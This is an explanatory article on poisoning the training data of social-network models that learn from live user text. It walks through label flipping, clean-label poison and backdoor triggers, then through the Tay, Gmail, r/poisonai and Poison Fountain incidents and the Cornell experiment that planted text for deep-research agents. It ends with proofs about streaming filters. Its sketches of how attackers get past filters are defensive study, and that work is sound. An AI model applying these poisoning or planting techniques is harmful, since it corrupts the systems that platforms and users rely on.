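# Detecting poisoned training data in social network models that keep learning from live user text

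## How platform models learn from live text, and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately putting material into a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Social platforms are unusually exposed to it because they train many of their models on what users write, click and report, and anyone with an account can do all three.

These models do different jobs. Spam filters identify unwanted bulk messages, toxicity classifiers score posts for abuse, and fake-news classifiers estimate whether an article is false. Bot detectors classify accounts as run by a person or a program. Some use a graph neural network, which combines an account's own features with those of linked accounts. Recommenders use records of clicks and follows to choose which posts to show. Chatbots are also included when a company tunes them on users' conversations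 and ratings.

Engineers keep such models current in one of two ways. In online learning, they adjust the model slightly after each new example or small batch to reduce its error on that data. In continual fine-tuning, they collect new data for a while and then train the existing model further on all of it. People use "continual" loosely for both. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on a chatbot that Meta put on a public website, has an asterisk on "continually" in its title to clarify that training would run in successive large batches, with no online updates. The difference matters for defence because people can inspect a collected batch before the model trains on it.

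### One update, step by step

*Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic update loop for a fake-news detector. New articles join those already in circulation. The platform collects a subset, adds it to everything it collected before, and updates the model on the enlarged set. The attacker introduces poison after new articles arrive but before the platform collects them, and needs access only to the stream of articles. A working system has more steps, and users can influence nearly all of them to some degree. One example is a platform that updates a toxicity classifier once a month.

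The platform first collects a sample of recent posts, together with the reports that users filed about them. Anyone who posts can influence this sample, and someone who runs fifty accounts has roughly fifty times the influence. Some developers also use active learning, in which software selects for labelling the posts that would teach the model most, typically those the model is least certain about. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) lists active learning among the ingredients of OpenAI's moderation classifier, along with an explicit taxonomy, labelling instructions and quality control. A user who deliberately writes borderline posts has a better than average chance of getting them into the training set when the selection rule favours posts the model is uncertain about.

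Users can have a great deal of influence over labelling or almost none. If trained staff label every example from written instructions, an attacker can choose the text but has no direct control over its label. If the platform uses reports or ratings as labels, the attacker can influence both. BlenderBot 3 let people rate its messages with a thumb up or down. In early figures, users liked 4.0% of the largest version's 9,197 messages and disliked about 3%, or some 370 likes and 275 dislikes. A few dozen people coordinating their ratings could have matched that total in an afternoon.

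Next the platform filters the text, using rules to reject suspicious examples before training (also called data sanitization). In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a series of language models on Twitter text. They dropped all tweets from the most active 1% of users, assuming that bots are among the busiest accounts, and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. They wanted clean text and did not design these filters with an attacker in mind. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it, could limit how much each account posts and vary the wording.

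Users cannot change the training run directly, but their old posts can still affect it. In the loop that Siciliano and colleagues describe, historical data stay in the training pool, so a poisoned article collected in March is also used in later updates.

Then engineers test the new version on examples kept out of training. Loureiro and colleagues set aside 300,000 tweets per quarter for this. On a platform under attack, test posts from the same stream, labeled in the same way, will also contain poison, and a model that has learned what the attacker intended will score well on them. Average scores can also hide damage limited to certain kinds of posts. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for monitoring toxicity classifiers, notes that during ordinary change, the text as a whole may shift only modestly while the model starts to miss more harmful content.

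Deployment gives an attacker feedback, because he can watch which posts are removed and which stay up. If the new version performs badly, engineers can roll back to a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the model. User complaints may alert them to the problem, but an attacker can file complaints too. Rolling back discards what the model learned from honest posts since the checkpoint, along with the effects of the poison. It also doesn't help for long if the poisoned posts remain in the pool for next month's training run.

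### Why platforms keep updating

A platform could close this route by training once and never again. The price would be a model that ages.

Loureiro and colleagues measured how language models age using pseudo-perplexity: they hid each word of a text in turn and checked how much probability the model gave to the hidden word. Lower scores are better. Their model trained on tweets up to March 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, which is 13.68% worse. A version that they kept training on another 4.2 million tweets every three months until the end of 2021 scored 4.46 on those same late tweets. Overall, they put the loss at almost 10% after one year. *Mind the Gap* (2021) had already found that a model predicted text from 2018 and 2019 less well the further back its training period lay.

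Platforms care more about a model's decisions than about how well it predicts words. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier that predicted which Stack Exchange questions would attract high engagement. The classifier was built on BERT, an older and widely used language model. Its performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular question above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so 0.5 is chance. When the classifier was trained once and never updated, its score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. With retraining every 13 weeks, the score mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 and rose to around 0.80 at each retraining. Engagement patterns probably change faster than abuse does, though, because readers are drawn to questions about current software.

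The measured loss is smaller for abuse. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) trained ten language models on each of two equal-sized sets of labelled tweets, one that stopped before the test period and one that included tweets from it. Leaving out the recent tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points on hate speech, 2.4 on recognising names and 0.8 on topics, and made no real difference to sentiment. The hate-speech test tweets dated from the eleven days straight after the training data ended, so new events are a much likelier cause of the gap than slow change in the language. Part of the gap also came from the training sets' different shares of hateful tweets, because it narrowed but did not close when the researchers evened out the shares. *HALTT* (2026), which compiles a historical lexicon of hateful terms,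 says earlier studies consistently found sharp drops on text far in time from the training data, but how sharp the drop is seems to depend a good deal on the dataset.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that, on the topic and name tasks, models whose general pre-training text already covered the test period gained about as much from recent labelled tweets as models without that text, or more. Recent raw text therefore did not replace recent labels. Labels are also what a platform has least of, since nobody has them for future text when building a model, as *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) points out. This matters more for poisoning than the size of the loss, because a platform in a hurry will be tempted to get labels from its own users, the cheapest source.

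Larger language models have not solved this problem. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. On hateful posts, GPT-4o's F1, a score that combines precision and recall (both explained below), fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, so a lack of recent text cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that models rely on older word associations, for which they have more evidence. Their example is "gammon", a cut of ham that became a political insult. In a second experiment, they replaced one word in a sentence with a newly coined word of the same meaning, and 6 of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10% of the time. Those models are no longer recent. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) finds that later releases tended to do better on new Chinese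 coinages, but every service and model it compared still did worse on them than on ordinary samples.

Platform rules change, as does the language people use. *Case as Judge* (2026) assembled 50,000 social media notes, including 10,000 whose correct label changed when the policy did. Its system consults an editable library of decided cases, so a new policy doesn't require retraining. This looks like a real gain in safety if staff choose the cases, but if they come from user reports, attackers can again poison the system through user input.

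Platforms have good reason to keep updating their models, but the updates also give attackers a way in. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a parallel case from industrial plants in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Plant operators often retrain their intrusion detectors because normal sensor readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, and the detector then misses the real attack.

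### Kinds of poisoning

Researchers classify poisoning partly by the attacker's goal. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this indiscriminate poisoning, and NIST calls it an availability attack. On a social network, a crowd might report posts at random until the toxicity classifier is too erratic to use. Such damage tends to show up in the ordinary performance figures.

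Targeted poisoning aims at one item or a small set of items. For example, a campaign that wants a platform to mark a newspaper's true report as false could circulate invented articles that resemble it. The platform's checkers would correctly label those articles false, and a model trained on the labels could then mark the true report as false too. Siciliano and colleagues study this goal for an attacker who never alters the target article, but they tested their own attacks, which used false labels, on 10,000 synthetic numbers rather than news. Targeted attacks can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, and NIST describes them as notoriously hard to defend against.

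A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Spammers might get a rare phrase into many posts that the platform labels harmless, then put the phrase into advertisements so that the spam filter lets them through. The filter works normally on posts without the phrase. NIST notes that, in the attacks published so far, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs. This condition is hard to meet for software in a laboratory, but a social media user meets it by writing both the posts used for training and the posts the trained model judges.

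The other common terms describe the attacker's method, and the same method can serve different goals. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines label flipping as changing the labels while leaving the data unchanged. A group that reports a rival community's ordinary posts as hate speech is flipping labels if the platform accepts the reports. Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels look correct to a human reader. For example, accounts might post real insults that each mention a certain football club. Moderators correctly label the posts as toxic, the classifier learns to associate the club's name with toxicity, and the platform then hides supporters' match reports.

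NIST describes an early untargeted attack on email filters in which researchers produced spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The spam's labels were technically correct, but a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail. Definitions of poisoning that require a false label miss cases like this. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest form of poisoning as a trigger plus a changed label. This fits much of the experimental work, but a platform that only searches for wrong labels would pass every post about the football club.

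### Things that resemble poisoning

Fooling a finished model is different from poisoning it. Someone who misspells a slur to get it past the toxicity classifier has made an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model err. The model stays the same and only that post gets through, whereas poison changes how the next version classifies other people's posts. On a platform that trains on live text, one post can do both. If the misspelled slur stays up, nobody reports it, and the platform treats unreported posts as harmless, the post becomes poison at the next update.

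Drift is change over time in what people write, or in what a given text means, without any attack, as happened with "gammon". In the data, drift can look just like a campaign, because in both cases many accounts start using an ordinary word in a new way within a short time. They differ in intent, which no classifier measures. The tools used to score text also change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites an audit in which scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, differed enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models under test.

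Honest people also label badly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which people labelling abusive language judged it differently from one session to the next and under different working conditions. Shuster and colleagues had paid crowdworkers check users' ratings of the smaller version of BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. Three crowdworkers looked at each message, and one objection was enough to count it as disliked, which makes users' likes look less accurate and their dislikes more accurate. The researchers also left open how much of the disagreement came from hostile users, so the other 30% of likes should not be read as sabotage. Some users were hostile, however. The crowdworkers judged 31% of what people wrote to the bot to be bad, and 42% of that to be rude or inappropriate.

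The last case that resembles poisoning is planted text that a chatbot only looks up. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet while answering, and it added what it found to the conversation before composing its reply, so a false web page could mislead it without any training. Removing the page ends the effect, apart from whatever remains in the conversation. NIST lists poisoning separately from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read at run time. However, a reply based on the false page may become a training example if the company later trains on its conversation logs.

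### What an attacker may know and control

A person with one account controls only a few posts and reports, and can see little more than whether his own posts stay up. If the platform trains on a small sample of posts, his may never be included.

A coordinated group is in a much better position. It can supply a noticeable share of the posts on a narrow subject, file reports together, and submit variants of a message to learn which ones the platform removes. This last ability is called query access. The group can also train a substitute model on public posts and design the poison against it, hoping the poison also works on the real model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks that assume incomplete knowledge of the target rely on such substitutes.

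The most knowledgeable attacker, called a white-box attacker, knows the training data, the model and the training method. Cinà and colleagues treat this as a worst case that is useful for testing defences but not always realistic. It is sometimes realistic enough, as with BlenderBot 3, because Meta published the model's code and weights and planned to release the conversations as well. Some attacks also require knowing in advance exactly which input the model should get wrong. This is hard for an outsider targeting someone else's future post, but easy for an attacker who plans to write the post himself.

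Ordinary users, no matter how many there are, cannot change the model's parameters directly or edit its training code. The attacks relevant here work through posts, links, reports and ratings.

### Why a good detector mostly flags honest posts

The obvious defense is a detector that identifies poisoned examples before training. Three figures describe how well it works. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and it depends on how much of the data is poisoned.

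Suppose a platform collects 1,000,000 posts a day, 1,000 of them poisoned. Its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be good for text.

- Of the 1,000 poisoned posts it flags 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 honest posts it flags 1%, which is 9,990.
- It flags 10,940 posts altogether, and 950 of them are poisoned, so its precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 8.7%.

The detector flags more than ten honest posts for every poisoned one. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 1,000 poisoned posts would still have a precision of only 9.1%. For half of the flagged posts to be poisoned, the platform would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of the original rate.

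The harm from false positives depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it only leaves them out of training, it still has 989,010 honest posts, and losing a random 1% would do little harm. But the loss is unlikely to be random, because a detector that searches for unusual text will tend to flag minority dialects and new slang, and new slang is a large part of what the update was meant to learn. If staff have to read every flagged post, one day's posts take 182 hours at one minute each. If the platform suspends the accounts that wrote them, thousands of honest people lose their accounts.

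On a day without an attack, the same detector flags 10,000 honest posts, so its precision is zero. If 10,000 of the million posts are poisoned, its precision rises to 49%. In a test set where one post in ten is poisoned, it reaches 91%, although the detector hasn't changed. A precision figure from an experiment therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test data was poisoned.

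## What has been observed in deployed systems

Outsiders cannot measure how much of a real platform's incoming data is poisoned. They must rely on public incidents, occasional company statements, and press reports that use "poisoning" to mean several different things. These sources document many attempts, but evidence that an attempt changed a trained model is much harder to find.

### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company had built it for research on "conversational training", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours the account was posting racist messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a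 vulnerability.

Users may have taught the chatbot Tay to be racist, as many people remember, but PCWorld pointed out at the time that Lee had not said how the attack worked. The popular explanation was that users typed "repeat after me", and that Tay both parroted the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary. Only adding the phrase to its vocabulary would be poisoning, because a program can echo text on command from its first minute online without learning anything.

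eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts itself. This is the best reason to think that Tay learned something, but not a strong one, because an original post could also have drawn on earlier lines of the same conversation or on the text Microsoft had used to train the bot before launch. Asking the first and last versions the same questions from a new account would have shown whether anything lasting had changed.

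Tay is better evidence about attackers. Its attackers were unpaid and needed only ordinary accounts and less than a day. Six years later, some BlenderBot 3 users were hostile in much the same way.

### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", a form of label flipping. He counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Since only a recipient can report an email, the groups presumably also controlled many mailboxes. Bursztein describes black-market forums that routinely sell accounts and IP addresses.

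In the Gmail case, the company's own specialist described attacks, with dates, on a classifier that learns from user reports, so the route and the intent are not in doubt. He did not say whether any of the four attempts changed how the filter behaved, but laboratory work makes it plausible that one could have. Ten years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages, and in a separate attack had stopped victims from receiving particular emails. Gmail was a harder target because it combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, and because 1% of its training messages would be an enormous number of emails.

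Bursztein recommends three precautions. A platform can cap or discount the examples that any one user contributes. It can run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their results. It can also refuse to launch a version that fails on a fixed, hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages. The cap works only as well as the platform can tell users apart, and Bursztein says that limits per account helped create the market in fake accounts.

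He also describes users turning feedback against honest content. In 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google stores, hoping to lower its ranking. This is evidence of motive and scale but not of poisoning, because a ranking can fall without any model being retrained. He also observed that attackers sometimes added fake likes to innocent people's posts, either to hide their own activity or to get the platform to punish the posts' owners. This matters more for detection, because a platform that looks for whoever gained from manipulated data can accuse the wrong person.

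### Who trains on posts now, and how quickly poison could act

Language models now also learn from social media. Reddit signed agreements in 2024 that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and by the end of 2025, X, Meta and LinkedIn had told users that they could train AI models on public posts. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem*, a Polish magazine article from 2026, calls Reddit comments one of the more important sources of text for such models. Outsiders still have to guess which posts a company kept and when it last trained on them.

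Poisoned data can take effect much faster in some kinds of model than in others. If a recommender learns online from clicks, a group with enough accounts could shift what it shows within hours, watch the result and adjust. A comment meant for a language model takes longer, because it has to be collected, get past the filters for duplicates and junk, and then wait for the next training run. The attacker may never learn whether it had any effect. But the comment can stay on a public page for years, where every later collection may pick it up again.

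Reddit has described its filtering in general terms. In AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), a spokesperson said the company bans accounts, relies on moderators, and increasingly uses language models to find subtle patterns of coordinated fake behaviour. The spokesperson said recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. The spokesperson did not say how many fake posts Reddit missed or how many honest ones it removed, so readers cannot calculate precision or recall from these figures.

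Reddit also filters posts with its readers in mind. A Reddit spokesperson said the company took no action against a community devoted to feeding false stories to AI systems because the content was clearly satire and so would not generally count as misleading. That rule is sensible for people, who recognize the satire, but a company that trains a model on the posts cannot assume that text is safe to learn from just because the platform left it up.

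### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

The community is r/poisonai, which AdNews also calls r/poison. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews describes its activity as guerrilla warfare against AI systems. RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, a Russian news report, describes it more mildly, as a satirical group that wants to show how easily false information misleads AI models. Each description probably fits some members.

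The members post absurdities and then agree with each other. They have advised people to grow a house by watering bricks and have insisted that blue whales are orange. Their favourite false story is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. Dozens of posts mourned him, one member forged an obituary attributed to Donald Trump, and commenters played along. These posts are well designed to fool a system that treats agreement among many people as a sign of truth. However, a company can easily exclude them by dropping the whole community by name.

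It is unclear whether any of this has changed a trained model. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective" at influencing how an AI interprets a situation, but the article's example is a search summary, which requires no training. By contrast, RTVI reports that some members posted complaints that various AI models wrongly called Vance alive and dismissed his death as satirical disinformation. The complaints were part of the joke, but if they describe real answers, those models had correctly rejected the false claim.

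A proper test would ask a model about Vance with its web search switched off, then put the same questions to an earlier version whose training data ended before January 2026. Models make plenty of factual errors unprompted, but the rabies claim is so odd that a model would be very unlikely to produce it independently. Ford also suggests that AI companies tolerate some poisoned posts because the posts still teach grammar, vocabulary and jargon. If so, a model could learn from the writing on r/poisonai without picking up its false claims.

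The Poison Fountain project started in early January 2026. Futurism reported that month that the project's website included the statement "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project gives website owners links to a practically endless stream of corrupted data, mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs, to hide in their pages where programs that collect training text will find them. An anonymous insider, the only source for the claim, told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

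The scheme needs people who run websites, so ordinary social media users are not its main recruits. Its goal is untargeted damage, a much broader aim than in the experiments described later, where about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Futurism wrote that it was unclear how widely people would adopt the method and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that companies filter, clean and review their data long before training, so poisoning a commercial model is considerably harder than planting a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia. It also warns that the narrower systems used by hospitals or banks may have fewer checks. Neither outlet reports that the campaigns have damaged a trained model. So far, these efforts show that tens of thousands of people will follow a poisoning project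 and that some people want to do serious harm, but not that the projects work.

### Changing an answer without changing a model

The most cited success of r/poisonai came in June 2026. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature writes a short answer above the search results. On 25 June, it was displaying the claim that Trump and Vance had died of rabies, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The answer cited two sources. One was WKNA49, which RTVI describes as a fake local news site that publishes AI-generated stories and uses screenshots from r/poisonai. The other was a genuine ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention either politician.

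OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the error to poisoned training data. The details fit much better with the software having looked up pages and summarised them. The answer cited the false article. It described a death dated 7 June, only 18 days earlier, which leaves very little time for a company to collect the story, train a model on it and release the result. DuckDuckGo also fixed the answer quickly, which would have been hard if the false story had been in the parameters of the other companies' language models it relies on. The company said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

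Users invented the story on Reddit, a fake news site copied it, and the search engine cited that site. A rule that excluded r/poisonai would not have blocked the copy. Poisoned text could enter a training set the same way, so blocking known bad communities may not be enough to protect a model.

In February 2026 a BBC reporter planted a web page that led ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to describe him as a champion hot dog eater. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discussed the stunt. Its title suggests training, but the stunt is another case of planted web text changing an answer. The reporter told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had found more serious examples, including health information drawn from a fake study that a company had put online.

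In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first posted in May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how well this kind of planting works. They studied deep-research agents, programs that break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems and found that the searches kept returning the same few pages, which can limit how much the extra searches dilute a single planted comment. Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar sites made up 17% to 23% of the addresses retrieved, and one YouTube video came up for 11 different questions.

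They then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words to the page's short summary. The words recommended something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The table shows the results when they altered one page per topic.

| System | Runs in which the altered page came back | Share of those runs whose report named the invented item | Share of all runs whose report named it |
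|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the relevant one for an attacker, who cannot make the search engine return his page. The headline figure of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column. Results also varied by topic. When the search engine returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the underlying language model is more likely to treat unknown cryptocurrencies as suspect.

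In a harder version, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything retrieved, but the invented item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. That version altered three pages per topic, so the difference between the two sets of figures can't be attributed to text length alone.

Press accounts overstated these results. Arab48 reported in July that 13 words could influence answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but Zhang and colleagues did not attack either company's products, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. They only counted the sources that OpenAI's and Google's research tools cited. Google's Gemini tool took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-written content, and OpenAI's took 0.4%, or three citations out of 748. The gap suggests that the two products are not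 equally exposed, although a system may read pages it does not cite. The systems that were attacked also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the attack results are a poor guide to what current products would do.

The tests of defences apply more directly to training data. A common filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because planted text is expected to read strangely. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 honest ones of similar length and found the planted ones slightly more fluent. Such a filter would have tended to reject honest comments and keep the advertising. Rejecting the more fluent text instead would hardly help, because the best of the three scores they tried picked out the planted snippet from a random pair only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

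Excluding all user-written sites stopped the attack. The researchers say that this degrades the reports, though their quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score is insensitive to the loss of first-hand accounts, which is reasonable, but it means that the harm to the reports is largely unmeasured. A social network that trains a model on its own users' language can't exclude user-written text.

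### From staged attacks to real ones

After an early version of the Cornell paper attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already planting such comments there, and changed how they moderated. In response, the researchers ran another simulation on 460 supplement questions. The planted text came back in 99 runs, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, recommended a compound that does not exist.

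Sellers plant recommendations to make money, and they are likely to continue after people stop planting jokes. The research firm Semrush examined 126 million AI answers from January to April 2026 and counted Reddit as a source about 77 million times, according to Krytyka Polityczna, so sellers have an obvious interest in being mentioned there. Marketers call the practice "AI-engine optimisation", and Ford remarks that whether it is poisoning or a brand campaign depends on your perspective. The distinction makes little difference to a company that later trains on the same threads, because a recommendation planted to change today's search answer can become training data next year, even if the seller never thought about training.

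Planted commercial text of this sort is meant to go unnoticed, whereas the rabies story and Tay's posts became news because they were obviously absurd. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how common quiet attacks are. False text can also last a long time. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which stayed up for more than a decade before people exposed them in 2022. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, so some language models may well have learned from those articles.

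The companies are better placed to find such attacks because they have the reports, the account records and the older versions of their models. They also have a practical reason to say little. Bursztein advises platforms to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and as late as possible. If Google had announced that one of the four attempts on Gmail had succeeded, the spammers would have known which one to repeat.

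## What theory proves about filtering a data stream

Companies rarely reveal whether an attack on their training data worked, but mathematicians can prove how far an attacker could move a model, given assumptions about the model, the filter and the attacker. Most of the proofs below concern linear classifiers, which are far simpler than large language models. These proofs still matter to platforms because engineers can use a fixed language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, then train only a linear classifier on those numbers.

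### How one example moves the model

A linear classifier has one weight for each number in the list. To judge a post, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. In a toxicity classifier, a total above zero means "toxic". Write x for the post's numbers, θ for the weights, θ·x for the total, and y for the label, which is +1 for toxic and −1 for harmless. In online learning, each new example changes the weights from θ to θ′:

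θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(θ, x, y)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about the example. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step away from it. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the rule becomes

θ′ = θ + η y x / (1 + exp(y θ·x))

Training on a post labelled toxic moves the weights towards the post's features, and training on a post labelled harmless moves them away. The change is large if the model misclassified the post and tiny if it classified it correctly with high confidence.

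Poisoned examples update the model by the same rule as clean ones, so an attacker who wants the weights to reach some target θ* chooses examples that push them there. A filter limits which examples the attacker can use. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) describe a filter as the set of examples it admits. The learner updates the model on examples in the set and ignores the rest. This covers every fixed rule for accepting or rejecting single examples.

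Their main analysis assumes a very strong attacker who knows the whole stream, the filter and the learning rate, and can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in the stream. The attacker succeeds if the final weights are close enough to θ*. Wang and Chaudhuri had introduced this setting in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018). They called it semi-online because the model learns online but the attack is judged only by the final weights.

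### Four filters and when they fail

The norm filter rejects only examples whose vectors have a norm greater than R. Wang and colleagues prove that it always permits fast poisoning. Each poisoned example can move the model a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to θ*, so getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. Lowering R raises that number but also excludes honest posts.

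For the other filters, the result depends on how the admitted examples can push the model's weights. A post with features x and the label "toxic" has the same effect on the weights as one with features −x and the label "harmless", so all the admitted examples can be represented as a single set of pushes. If the set includes pushes of every size down to zero in exactly the direction the attacker needs, poisoning is fast. If all the pushes fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in that direction, the attacker can never reach θ*, because no sum of the pushes points in that direction. Between these cases, poisoning can range from fast to impossible.

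A model with one weight shows why small pushes matter. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the attacker wants it to be exactly 1, and the learning rate is 1. One example with x of about 1.63 is enough. If the filter admits only x = 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it admits only x = 20, at least 551, because the model is already so confident about such examples that it barely learns from them. If the filter admits only x = 2.5, the first example raises the weight to about 1.06 and no later example can lower it. The researchers' definition counts this attack as impossible, although the result would satisfy an attacker who only wanted a weight of at least 1.

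The table gives the conditions for all four filters. The centroid of a class is the average of its examples, written μ₊ for toxic posts and μ₋ for harmless ones. The filter's threshold is τ.

| Filter | What it admits | When poisoning is fast | When the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Examples of length at most R | Always | Never |
| Distance to centroid | Examples within τ of the centroid of their labelled class | τ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid | Both centroids lie away from the attacker's direction, and τ is too small to reach across |
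| Slab | Examples within a band around their class centroid, measured only along the line between the two centroids | Either band contains the origin | Neither band contains the origin, and both lie away from the attacker's direction |
| Labelling oracle | Examples of length at most R, with labels from an independent labeller | The labels allow pushes of every small size in the attacker's direction | All available pushes fit in a convex region that misses that direction |

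In their experiments, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average of all the data, which puts the origin roughly midway between the classes if the classes are similar in size. A distance or slab filter is therefore easy to beat once it is loose enough to accept a post labeled toxic that lies halfway between typical toxic and typical harmless posts.

The slab filter gives an example the score |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|, where μ_y is the centroid of the class named by its label, and rejects it if the score exceeds τ. This works well against an attacker who wants to reverse the classifier, since he needs examples on the wrong side along the line through the two class centroids. Only the overall limit R restricts examples at right angles to that line. In the earlier example of real insults that mention a football club, the posts could have ordinary scores and still raise the weight on the club's name.

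The labelling oracle has a similar gap. Careful labelling prevents a great deal of damage but still allows clean-label poison. If the labeller's own rule is linear, the pushes available to an attacker fill the half of a ball that agrees with that rule. These pushes cannot reverse the classifier, but they can quickly move it in any direction less than 90 degrees from the labeller's rule, including one that makes it treat an irrelevant word as a sign of toxicity.

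The distance and slab filters also need a clean starting sample. Wang and colleagues calculate the centroids from examples that the attacker cannot influence, so even an attacker who knows exactly where the boundaries lie cannot move them. A platform would have to collect such a sample by hand and replace it as language changes, without letting the attacker contribute to the replacement.

### What happened in the experiments

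Wang and colleagues tested the norm, distance and slab filters with logistic regression on four tasks: medical records of breast tumours, images of handwritten ones and sevens, images of bags and sandals, and film reviews from IMDB. They did not test the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions. Of the four datasets, the reviews are the most like social media posts. Software turned each review into 100 numbers before training.

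In the semi-online tests, the attacker tried to make the model learn the reverse of the honest classifier. He added his examples at the end of the stream, using 80 for the tumour data, 100 for each image task and 200 for the reviews. Loose filters mostly let him get close to his target, as the theory predicts. The slab filter stopped him even with a threshold that admitted 70% to 80% of honest examples. An attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which gets past many filters when a model trains on a fixed data set, did badly here because it ignores the order in which examples arrive.

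A second set of tests more closely resembles a live platform. The attacker sees only the past, can add poison only at preset positions, and wants the model to make many mistakes throughout the stream. With 10% of the stream poisoned, the slab filter gave the lowest error on all four tasks, and the norm filter was the weakest overall. The distance filter beat the norm filter on the tumour data and both image tasks but not on the reviews. Results were similar at 20% poisoning, and the slab filter still kept errors low.

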